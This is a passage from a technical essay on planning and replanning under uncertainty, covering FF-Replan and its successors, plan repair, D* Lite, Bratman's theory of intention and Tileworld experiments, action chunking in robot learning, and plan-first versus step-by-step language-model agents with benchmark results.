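The 2018 blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarises Little and Thiebaux's account of when such failures occur. There must be more than one way to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely without giving up on the goal. Their smallest example is a person stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Both versions of FF-Replan instead climb down alone, which is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

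A better simplification solves the roof problem. It gives each outcome a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the most likely single course of events. Climbing down safely then has a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of 0.

The same method fails in the tire example. If the short road has six moves and the long one has twelve, any particular sequence of flats and safe arrivals has probability 0.5⁶ = 1/64 on the short road and 0.5¹² = 1/4,096 on the long one. The long road always succeeds, but a planner that compares single sequences can't add up the probabilities of the long road's 4,096 sequences, so it chooses the short road.

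### Preparing for the flat

Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, kept the fast classical planner but stopped it from choosing the outcomes of random events. Before planning, their program randomly determines whether a move at each future moment would cause a flat tire, which leaves an ordinary classical problem. It solves many of these sampled futures for each possible first action, takes the action with the best average result, and repeats the process after the next move.

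With five stops on the short road, about 29 futures in 30 contain a flat that strands the car. The long road works in all 30, so the program takes it. This approach beat FF-Replan on many problems, but it takes a lot of computation. With three possible first actions and 30 futures, the program has to solve 90 planning problems for every move. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues described the amount of computation as very high and proposed ways to reduce it in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*.

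Hindsight can also mislead a planner. Suppose a driver can cross a river by either of two bridges or by a slow but safe ferry. One bridge will collapse under the car, and a coin toss at the moment of crossing decides which. In each sampled future the toss has already happened, so the planner chooses the sound bridge, and driving to the bridges looks as safe as taking the ferry. A real driver would have a one-in-two chance of choosing the bridge that collapses.

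Another remedy is to plan for a limited number of failures. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) divides the outcomes of each action into expected ones and exceptions. Its planner prepares for up to k exceptions and ignores any beyond that. Allowing for one flat is enough in the two-road example, because a single flat anywhere on the short road ends the trip, while on the long road the car can always continue. If a flat happens, the planner makes a new plan that allows for one more.

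They also point out that a planner can solve the triangle problem without any probabilities if it assumes that every move causes a flat. Only the route with a spare at every stop then leads to the goal, whatever the size of the triangle. But assuming the worst doesn't always work, since a planner that assumes its arm drops every block will never find a way to build a tower. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore try out different assumptions on small problems from a domain and use the best one on larger problems.

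RFF, which won the 2008 competition, starts with one plan and looks for states outside it that the agent might reach by chance. It adds partial plans for those states and continues until the agent is unlikely to reach a state that no plan covers. A robot using RFF would do some of its replanning before leaving home.

A planner could also model the probabilities in full, but Pineda and Zilberstein note that even telling whether a solution exists is EXPTIME-complete for compactly described problems. This means the worst cases provably take exponential time, which the hardness results for classical planning do not establish. *ASNets* (2019) tests two planners that reason about chance, each with two ways of estimating the distance to the goal. On a triangle of size 4, all four combinations reached the goal 30 times out of 30. At size 9 the best reached it 3 times out of 30, and from size 13 on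 none solved the problem.

The problem still affects newer methods. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), an agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for getting stuck, and loses 0.1 for each step. The tested methods reached the goal in 47% to 58% of runs, depending on the method and the scale of the rewards.

Chan and colleagues call a policy safe if it reaches the goal with probability 1. Taking the long road is one such policy, but replanners generally don't guarantee that they will find it. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz proposes a replanner meant to provide this guarantee, using techniques from operations research.

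So replanning is enough when mistakes can be undone and do little harm. Otherwise, some part of the system has to consider the failure before the agent acts, and the methods above differ mainly in how many failures they consider and how much computation they need. This does not fully support Agre and Chapman's view, because an improviser without foresight would also take the short road.

### Keeping the old plan

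FF-Replan makes its new plan from scratch, even if only one step of the old one has failed. Plan repair alters the old plan instead. Once the car is stuck, repair helps no more than replanning does, but its supporters expect it to be quicker and less disruptive.

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) tested the claim about speed mathematically. They defined repair as keeping as many steps of the old plan as possible, and asked how hard it is to tell whether some new plan keeps at least k of them. If k is zero, this is the question of whether a plan exists, so repair cannot be easier than planning in general. They also proved that it is no harder, since both problems are PSPACE-complete.

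Repairing a plan can be about as hard as planning from scratch, even when the new problem closely resembles the old one. If you had a quick method for adjusting a plan whenever the goal gained one more fact, you could also plan from scratch quickly. You would start with the empty plan, which achieves a goal with no facts in it, and add the facts of a hard goal one at a time, adjusting the plan after each. Nebel and Koehler proved a result of this kind for problems that differ in a single goal fact.

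Requiring a planner to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make its task harder. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems in which making a new plan is easy but making the smallest change to the old one is NP-complete. They concluded that a planner should insist on small changes only when keeping the old steps is valuable in itself, as it may be during execution. If the goal is only to save time, the planner should treat the old plan as a source of useful pieces.

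These are worst-case results, like Chapman's and Bylander's, so repair could still be faster on ordinary problems. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) found in *Plan stability* that their repair program produced new plans faster than replanning did, and that these plans were closer to the originals. They called this closeness stability and argued that it is worth having.

Planning again from scratch can disrupt people who depend on the original plan. If a delivery firm's van breaks down at noon, a new schedule might save a few kilometres but move dozens of deliveries that the firm has already promised for a certain hour. A repaired schedule shares out the broken van's parcels and leaves the other deliveries alone. Repair methods did not guarantee the smallest possible change until 2022, when *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* introduced a method that does so by translating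 the repair into another planning problem.

### Keeping the calculations

D* Lite, a route-finding algorithm that Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev introduced in 2002, saves computation by reusing the results of its previous search, without necessarily keeping the previous route. A robot on a grid uses it to find the shortest route to a goal and to update that route when its sensors detect an obstacle that was not on the map.

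The program searches backwards from the goal and stores g(s), the distance from square s to the goal. Distances to the goal stay correct as the robot moves, whereas distances from the robot would not. It also stores a second number, computed from the neighbouring squares s′ and the cost c of moving to them:

rhs(s) = min over s′ of ( c(s, s′) + g(s′) )

Normally g and rhs agree. Suppose the robot is on square A, which is next to squares B and C. B is 4 steps from the goal and C is 6 steps away by a separate route, so A is 5 steps away. If the robot finds the way to B blocked, rhs(A) becomes 7 while g(A) is still 5. The program puts squares whose two values differ in a queue, corrects them, and checks whether the correction affects their neighbours. Squares between B and the goal keep their old distances, and the program stops as soon as no remaining correction could change the robot's route.

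The new route is as short as one from a fresh search, though it may be very different from the old one. How much computation this saves depends on where the obstacle is. An obstacle near the robot usually affects few distances, but one right beside the goal can change almost all of them, and then the bookkeeping may take more computation than starting again.

### What counts as a repair?

Hierarchical plans, like those of Sacerdoti's NOAH, can also record which ready-made method produced each step. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, studied three recent programs that repair such plans and found that they use different definitions of repair.

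Suppose you have two methods for getting to the airport. One is to buy a train ticket, walk to the platform and board the train. The other is to walk to the taxi rank, hire a taxi and ride in it. You have reached the platform when the railway cancels the train. The programs SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would switch to the taxi method. A third approach, which Zaidins and colleagues call Rewrite, requires a single plan that includes the steps already taken. Neither method begins with a train ticket and ends in a taxi, so Rewrite reports that no repair exists.

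That seems foolish for a traveller, but could be right for a laboratory protocol, where half of one procedure followed by all of another may be worthless. Conversely, Rewrite can sometimes treat the steps already taken as the start of a different method, and so find repairs that the other two programs miss.

SHOPFixer records which steps supply the conditions that later steps and methods need, so it can go straight to the part of the plan that a disturbance has damaged. IPyHOPPER keeps no such record. It tries another method for the failed task, simulates the rest of the plan, and repairs the next failure, if any. It checks only whether each action is possible, while SHOPFixer also checks whether the method behind the action still applies. IPyHOPPER could therefore produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer cannot.

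Zaidins and colleagues timed IPyHOPPER, SHOPFixer and Rewrite on problems about manufacturing orders, planetary rovers and satellites. IPyHOPPER could be fastest on small problems because it does so little preparation, while SHOPFixer's records helped on larger ones. Rewrite was often the slowest because it recomputes so much of the plan. Some of its slowness may come from the software rather than the method. No working version of Rewrite was available, so they had to write their own, and only one planner could both read and solve the problems it generated.

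## How often should an agent look again and reconsider?

A replanner can respond only to trouble it detects, so its success depends on how often it checks. The competition server sent FF-Replan the complete state after every action, but most robots have to divide their time between moving, sensing and thinking. A robot can also sense and reconsider at different rates. It may read its wheel positions a thousand times a second but reconsider where it is going only once an hour.

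### What a look is worth

Suppose a robot is trying to stay at the point 0 on a line while small random errors push it about. Its position follows this rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the position at step t, u(t) is the movement the robot commands, and w(t) is a random error with standard deviation s, independent of earlier errors.

A robot that looks at every step can command u(t) = −x(t), which cancels all but the latest error and keeps the robot within about s of its target. A robot that runs open loop for 100 steps collects 100 errors, some of which cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the total has variance 100s² and standard deviation 10s. If s is 1 cm, the open-loop robot ends up about 10 cm off.

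Ten centimetres may be tolerable. But some errors grow by themselves, as with a broom balanced on a palm, which falls faster the further it leans. Suppose each step enlarges the existing error by 10%:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Suppose each step multiplies a robot's existing position error by 1.1 and adds an independent random error with standard deviation s. By step 100, the error from the first step has grown by a factor of 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500. After n steps without looking, the standard deviation of the total error is s × √((1.21ⁿ − 1) / 0.21). For n = 100 that is about 30,000s, or 300 m if s is 1 cm. A robot that corrects at every step is only about 1 cm off.

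| Steps between looks | Typical error just before a look, if errors only add up | The same, if errors also grow 10% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| 25 | 5 cm | 24 cm |
| 50 | 7 cm | 2.6 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 300 m |

Ten steps without looking do little harm whether or not errors grow, but a hundred are disastrous when errors grow. How long an agent can safely go without looking therefore depends mostly on whether small mistakes get bigger over time.

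The table assumes a perfect sensor. If readings are typically 5 cm off, a robot that fully corrects at every step copies the sensor's error into its own position and ends up about 5.1 cm off. In the world where errors only add up, it would do slightly better taking 25 steps without using the sensor. Engineers usually avoid this by correcting only part of the way, and correcting more when the sensor is more reliable.

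### Planning far ahead and acting briefly

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, combines a long plan with frequent looks. The controller repeats these steps:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It uses a model to find the best sequence of actions for the next H steps.
3. It carries out only the first action, or the first few.
4. It measures again and plans another H steps from the new state.

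The controller never carries out most of each plan, but it needs the later steps to choose the first one. Suppose a car is doing 20 metres a second and has to slow to 10 for a bend. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and 30 metres. A controller that plans three seconds ahead brakes in time, but one that plans only one second ahead does not account for the bend until it is 20 metres away, and the car enters it at about 14 metres a second. If the road is wet and the brakes work less well than the model predicts, the car is going faster than expected at the next measurement, and the controller brakes harder in its next plan.

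Unlike FF-Replan, a receding-horizon controller replans on schedule even if nothing has gone wrong. Each plan only has to be good for a moment, so the controller can use a rough model. It still needs a model and a way to score outcomes, however, and Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, consider this a serious obstacle in places as untidy as a home.

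A controller of this kind can still drive into a dead end beyond its horizon. It can also dither, like the robot that kept switching the fan and never reached the lamp. Similar dithering can happen whenever two plans are about equally good and small changes in the measurements keep switching the choice between them.

### Why bother to decide in advance?

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, which may be short when they need to act, so people do some of it earlier. They also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

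His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. Once he has settled on this, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he can work out how to get to the airport. He is seeing an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus. His existing plans determine which problem he has to solve and rule out some of the answers, but they could not do this if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday. Reconsidering also becomes more disruptive with time, because he has fitted other arrangements around the flight.

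Donald Davidson, another philosopher, had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs, with no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thought this overlooked the effort of reconsidering. Suppose you have chosen a play over a piano concert, and on the way to the theatre you learn that a string quartet is also performing. You might prefer the quartet if you stopped to compare it with the play. But if the gain is smaller than the effort of comparing them, it is reasonable to carry on to the theatre.

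This seems to require knowing the result of the comparison before making it. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, because someone who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get nowhere. A habit of reconsidering should therefore be judged by how well it serves the person in the long run, even though a good habit will sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for a program. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, so the agent spends no time weighing them. An override mechanism lets a conflicting option through if it meets preset conditions. They call the agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plans, and bold when it keeps to them.

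They illustrate the difference with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty terminal and brings a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, thinking cost more than it gained |
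| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, the plan did not change |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

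In the last two cases, Rosie does the same thing and fits the same slightly inferior tube. Only the cost of thinking differs.

Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can always avoid reconsidering when it isn't worthwhile. An agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option whenever it was inclined to reconsider. The designer can only adjust how readily the agent reconsiders. Rosie should reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up if tubes are expensive, and should ignore other spares if they differ very little. As with the pen on the desk outside the kitchen, the override works only for the kinds of opportunity that its designer allowed for.

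### How the right answer depends on the world

A rough calculation shows how readily an agent should reconsider. Suppose that at each step there is a probability q that its goal becomes pointless, and that checking takes as long as c steps of work. If the agent checks every k steps, checking costs it c/k steps for each step of work. When the goal becomes pointless, the agent carries on for about k/2 steps before it finds out. The total loss for each step of work is about

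c/k + qk/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c/q). If a check costs two steps and the goal fails about once in 400, the agent should check every 40 steps, and it loses about a tenth of its effort. If the goal fails four times as often, it should check every 20 steps and will lose about a fifth. If each check costs four times as much, it should check half as often. If checking is free, it should check all the time.

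Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990 to study such questions by experiment. An agent on a grid moves tiles into holes to score points while avoiding obstacles. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, and the world keeps changing while the agent deliberates.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which seldom reconsidered their plans, with cautious agents, which reconsidered often. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they dropped hopeless plans sooner.

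Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment. The original Tileworld gave agents little to think about, since a hole was worth the same however they filled it. In the new version, tiles and holes have shapes, and matching them earns more points. An agent can carry several tiles, but then it burns fuel faster and has to visit a gas station sooner. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment, ranging from an agent that seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it detected. Each was tested at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks per combination, where a tick is the time it takes to move one square.

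More committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was widest when the world changed at a moderate rate, and statistically insignificant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task, so scores varied widely from run to run. In the fastest, both agents failed at almost everything. Pollack explains the peak by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. Agents have more options to consider and less time to consider them, which favours commitment, but each missed opportunity also matters more, which favours reconsidering.

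Pollack's bold agents never did significantly worse than the cautious ones, even in fast worlds, which fits poorly with Kinny and Georgeff's result. The two experiments used different tasks and different versions of the filter, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Both show that an agent that thinks slowly can do much worse if it thinks constantly, but they don't show that it should look less often, because the time-consuming part was weighing the options.

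### Why learned robots predict several actions at once

The same question has come up again in robot learning since about 2023. In imitation learning, people steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from the camera images. Most such networks now produce an action chunk, a short run of actions that the robot carries out before or while the network computes the next one. A typical chunk is 50 target positions, one every 20 milliseconds, or one second of movement.

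The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in each chunk the network predicts, and the execution horizon s is how many of them the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. This resembles receding-horizon control, but the execution horizon can be longer. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) note in *Bidirectional Decoding* that model predictive control typically carries out very few actions from each plan, often one, while robots trained by imitation may carry out eight, or fifty or more.

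Speed is one reason to predict several actions at once. According to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a large model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to make each prediction, while a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. If the network predicted one action at a time, the robot would spend most of its time waiting.

Another reason is that people's movements depend on things that a single image does not show. Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for five steps halfway through a task. The current image does not show whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over, so a network that gets only that image may pause for too long or not at all. A network that predicts ten actions at once can include the whole pause and the movement after it.

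Liu and colleagues tested how often a learner should look again in a simulated world with eleven positions in a row and a demonstrator that paused at the sixth. When every move worked, the learner that carried out ten actions at a time reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. When moves failed 40% of the time, the learner that looked after every action came closest. When they failed 20% of the time, carrying out five actions at a time worked best.

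Demonstrators also differ in style. Some go round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and both work. If the network selects a new action at every moment, the robot can start left, switch to right and hit the obstacle. Selecting a chunk of actions at once keeps the robot to one side for the length of that chunk.

Researchers often add that chunks reduce compounding errors, because a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift into situations its demonstrations never covered. Liu and colleagues find this puzzling, since the robot cannot correct a deviation in the middle of a chunk. The puzzle may come from mixing two kinds of error. Chunks can reduce a network's errors in choosing actions, but errors from outside still accumulate, as in the calculation above.

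While the robot carries out a chunk, only its motor controllers respond to disturbances, and they hold the commanded positions even when those positions are no longer sensible. Suppose computing each chunk takes a tenth of a second and the robot carries out half a second of it. The last action is then based on an image that is 0.6 seconds old. If the robot is reaching for a cube on a belt that moves at 5 cm a second, the cube has moved 3 cm since the image was taken.

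### Open loop against closed loop

Cheng Chi and colleagues, who introduced the widely used Diffusion Policy method in 2023, found that carrying out eight actions from each chunk worked best on most of their tasks. With fewer, the robot's movements became less consistent, and with more, it reacted too slowly.

Liu and colleagues measured how the balance shifts as the world becomes less predictable. They used a published controller for Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and added random noise to each movement. The open-loop version carried out several actions from each chunk, while the closed-loop version predicted a new chunk after every action.

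| Controller | Success with no noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Closed loop | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Closed loop with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Looking more often made the robot perform worse when there was no noise. Under strong noise, looking more often more than doubled the success rate, though even the closed-loop robot failed most of the time.

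Bidirectional Decoding, the method in the last row, tries to get both benefits. After every action, the network produces a batch of candidate chunks from the latest image, and the robot chooses one that is close to its previous choice. It also prefers candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained network and differ from that of a half-trained one. In effect, the robot looks all the time but needs a reason to change its plan, as Bratman recommended. Across seven simulated tasks, this beat plain closed-loop control by a relative 32%. In a test where a real robot dealt with a cup being pulled along on a string, it succeeded at least twice as often as the other methods. Choosing among 32 candidates on Push-T took about 27 milliseconds, compared with 13 for a single prediction.

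### Thinking while moving

These simulations ignored the network's computing time. In practice, the simplest way to run a slow network is to carry out part of a chunk, stop, wait for the next one, and continue. The stops take time and change the robot's motion, so it meets situations that were not in its training data.

Computing the next chunk while the robot is still moving avoids the stops, but the chunks may not fit together. Black and colleagues describe an arm that is passing over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that would take it under. Switching at once causes a violent jerk. Averaging the two chunks, a common remedy, can steer the arm between the two paths and into the obstacle.

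Their method, Real-Time Chunking, fits the new chunk to the old one. Suppose the network needs four steps of the robot's time to compute 16 new actions:

1. The robot will carry out the next four actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method fixes the first four new actions to match them.
2. The next seven new actions overlap with the rest of the old chunk. The method pulls them towards it, strongly at first and then less and less, so that they can respond to the latest image.
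3. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the network chooses them freely.

Black and colleagues first tested this on 12 simulated tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing. With Real-Time Chunking, success kept rising as the execution horizon got shorter. Plain switching between chunks did not benefit consistently from faster updates.

They also tested six tasks on two-armed robots, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. The network normally took 76 milliseconds to produce a chunk and 97 with Real-Time Chunking, and sending data to and from the computer added 10 to 20. Extra delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not slow robots using Real-Time Chunking, while robots that stopped and waited got steadily slower as the delay grew. Robots that averaged their chunks shook so badly with the extra delay that their safety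 stop switched them off.

On most tasks, the robots that stopped and waited had final scores similar to those of robots using Real-Time Chunking, because they could retry until time ran out. Real-Time Chunking had a large advantage in lighting the candle, which allowed no second attempt. As with replanning, a slow reaction mostly wastes time if the robot can undo its mistakes, but otherwise the robot fails the task.

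*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) criticises the method because the fitting adds delay, about 21 milliseconds in the tests above. It proposes training the network in advance to handle overlapping chunks, which adds no computation while the robot is moving.

### Moving objects in 2026

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shorter execution horizon always helps once the robot can compute while moving. Like Black and colleagues, they used π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In their main task, a robot arm had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt that was stationary, slow (2.5 cm a second) or fast (5 cm a second).

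When the robot used ten actions from each chunk, the versions that stopped to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, and the versions that computed while moving succeeded in 60% to 75%. Using fewer actions from each chunk makes the versions that stop perform worse, because the robot stops more often and the cube keeps moving during each stop.

For versions that compute while moving, the best horizon depended on how long the network had trained on the task. After 1,000 training steps, executing five actions from each chunk worked best, with 32 successes in 45 trials (71%). After 5,000 steps, fifteen actions worked best, with 30 successes in 45 trials (67%). The difference in success is negligible, but the best horizon changed because the longer-trained network had learned to begin each chunk with almost no movement. When the robot switched to a new chunk after five actions, the scene had hardly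 changed, so the network predicted the same slow start again. In successful trials, this network took 15.1 seconds and 61 predictions with a horizon of five, compared with 8.6 seconds and 12 predictions with a horizon of fifteen. Looking more often makes this kind of learned hesitation worse.

Getting an answer sooner also helped less than expected. In a separate task with stationary objects, FASTER, which sends out the first actions before computing the rest, delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds. Real-Time Chunking took about 0.33 seconds, yet the two did equally well on the conveyor. The best method, ABPolicy, took about 0.24 seconds and represents movements as smooth curves, each continuing from the last. Li and colleagues conclude that a fresh action helps only if the robot can follow it without a jump.

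On the fast belt, executing 30 actions a second instead of 20 raised ABPolicy's success rate from 13% to 93% and FASTER's from 0% to 33%. The robot finished the same chunk sooner, so the cube had less time to move away. Each rate comes from only 15 trials, but ABPolicy's increase from 2 successes to 14 is too large to attribute to luck.

Adding a small network, trained by trial and error to steer the 1,000-step version, raised that version's average success from 49% to between 64% and 69% when it used ten actions from each chunk. Shortening the horizon from ten actions to five, with no extra training, had raised it to 71%. A difference between two robot controllers compared at a single fixed horizon may therefore be due to the choice of horizon.

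### When commitment pays

Some of the advantage of long chunks comes from problems that engineers can remove, such as stops between chunks and jerks where they join. But chunks kept a small advantage in simulation even with a network fast enough to predict at every step. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) tests a network that needs only 6 milliseconds for each prediction. The network succeeded in 55.6% of trials when it predicted 16 actions at a time, 55.9% with 8, and 50.6% when it predicted a single action and looked again after each one. The test changed both the number of actions predicted and the number carried out before the next look, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

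The experiments are fairly consistent about when long commitment works better. It does when little changes during a chunk, when the demonstrations include pauses or conflicting styles that a single image does not reveal, and when a new prediction would mostly repeat the old one. It works worse when objects move by themselves, when movements often go wrong, and when a small error soon becomes a large one or cannot be undone. A single task can include both kinds of moment, such as reaching across an empty table and then closing the gripper on a moving cube.

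Several groups have therefore tried letting the robot vary its horizon. In a demonstration in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), the horizon grew while the arm reached for a cube and shrank while it grasped or placed it. Li and colleagues tested another method, in which the robot predicts 20 chunks at once and looks again sooner when they disagree. This method never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on the still and fast belts. Producing the extra chunks raised the delay from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds, and disagreement was a poor signal. The chunks may disagree because several ways of grasping the cube are equally good, in which case another look doesn't help. They may also agree just before the cube moves.

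Bratman and colleagues required the filter to use much less computation than the deliberation it prevents, which this method does not do. *PACE* (2026) comes closer. It uses a single chunk and predicts a new one at points where the planned movement slows down, so it needs no extra predictions. But because the timing depends on the robot's own planned movement, it doesn't change if someone moves the cube while the arm is travelling fast.

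## Do language-model agents need to revise their plans?

Many agents now act only on software. A program called a harness connects a language model to websites, email or code, runs the commands that the model writes, and returns the results as text. The agent's builder must decide how much the model should plan before it reads any results.

### A top contributor who turns out to be a bot

A step-by-step agent chooses one action, reads the result, and then chooses the next. A well-known early version is *ReAct* (2022), in which the model also writes some reasoning between actions. A plan-first agent writes the whole plan at the start and hands it to an executive, which may be an ordinary program or a second model.

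*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to follow the account that has contributed most to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Following an account means signing up for news of its activity. To extend the example, suppose that the top account belongs to a bot that updates the project automatically, and that its page has no Follow button.

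| Moment | Step by step | Whole plan first, run by an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Choose only the first click, on "Contributors" | Write four steps: open the list of contributors, take the first name, open that profile, click Follow |
| The list appears | Read that the top account is a bot, and open the profile of the person below it | Take the first name, which is the bot's |
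| The profile appears | Click Follow | Look for the Follow button, find none, and stop with an error |

The plan would have worked if the model had added a branch for bots. But someone has to think of such a case beforehand, as with the pen on the desk outside the kitchen. An executive that is itself a language model might handle the bot without a branch, because it can interpret the plan the way Agre and Chapman's walkers interpret their directions.

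The step-by-step agent handles this case, but it has to call the model for every click. Erdogan and colleagues also argue that, on long tasks, a model that chooses both the strategy and the individual clicks tends to lose track of what it has done and what remains.

Their own system lies between the two designs. One model plans and another carries out the plan, and after every action the planner reads the new page and rewrites the remaining steps. For example, once the list of contributors appears, the planner changes "follow the top contributor" to an instruction to follow a named account. The plan also serves as a memory, since each new version includes whatever information the agent still needs.

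### What the early results did and did not show

On questions that the model could research in Wikipedia, *ReAct* did better than a model that only produced actions and about as well as one that only reasoned. A critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), found that ReAct's success on planning tasks depended on the prompt including solved examples that closely resembled the new task, and that mixing written reasoning with the actions made little difference. This is a good reason to doubt early claims about reasoning between steps, but it does not show whether an agent should read the results of its actions, because the model read them throughout.

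Erdogan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of replanning. They tested their system on 165 tasks in copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. Both the planner and the executive were versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The executive in this table had been trained on similar tasks.

| Planner | Tasks completed, out of 165 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
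| None: the executive works step by step | 61 | 37.0% |
| A model with no training in planning these tasks | 39 | 23.6% |
| A trained model that plans once | 72 | 43.6% |
| A trained model that plans again after every action | 89 | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each plan and action | 95 | 57.6% |

The agent did worse with a bad plan than with no plan, apparently because the untrained planner wrote steps that did not fit the websites and misled the executive. With replanning, the agent completed 17 more tasks than with the best fixed plan. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the replanning model was also trained on examples of revised plans. But the improvement was even larger for an executive with no training on these tasks, whose success rate rose from 29.6% to 44.2%. With revised plans, it did about as well as the trained executive did with a fixed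 one.

The fixed plans failed mostly on tasks that depended on what a page contained, such as finding the most recent pending order. They did well on tasks like sorting a table or posting a comment, where the steps are the same whatever the page shows.

Two other ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its effect, suggest how much revision is worthwhile. *ELHPlan* (2025) tested two agents cooperating on simulated household tasks. The agents normally check their plans for likely problems in advance. When they replanned only after a failure or a conflict, they needed 44.4% more steps but used about half as much text from the model. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much time and computation replanning takes, as it did for Pollack's agents in Tileworld. In *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026), performance fell by roughly 6% when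 the planner trained without learning whether its actions had worked. It also fell when training made the planner predict more than about ten steps ahead, because errors in the distant predictions accumulated.

Losing track of a task is a separate problem from failing to notice a surprise, and written notes help with it. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays of office tasks, restarting the agent between days. Every model did better with any kind of stored memory than with none. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.6% of its tests without a memory and 60.4% with the notes that its harness keeps by default. Among the models run without a memory, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, apparently because it searched the records of its earlier sessions far more often than the others. The default notes record facts and working rules, so the result supports keeping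 a record more than keeping a plan.

### Writing the whole workflow in advance

The websites in the Plan-and-Act tests suited agents that check the page often. Office procedures seem a better case for planning ahead, because companies repeat them with different data. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 650 such procedures, with 64 tools for services such as Slack, Jira and Google Sheets.

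The plan-first model wrote one complete workflow for each procedure, which ran on about five sets of data without calling the model again. The workflow could contain branches, loops and error handling, so it was more like a small policy than a list of steps. The step-by-step model saw the actual data and chose each tool call after reading the previous result. The score averages a measure of how closely the run matched a reference run and a measure of whether it made the right changes and no others.

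| Model | Whole workflow first | Step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2% | 62.2% | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

Every model scored higher when it worked step by step than when it wrote the workflow first. The gap is much smaller for Claude Opus 5 than for GPT-3.5, but newer models do not always close it, as GLM-5.2 shows. Writing the workflow first does use much less computing. Across three models, working step by step took on average 23 times as many model calls.

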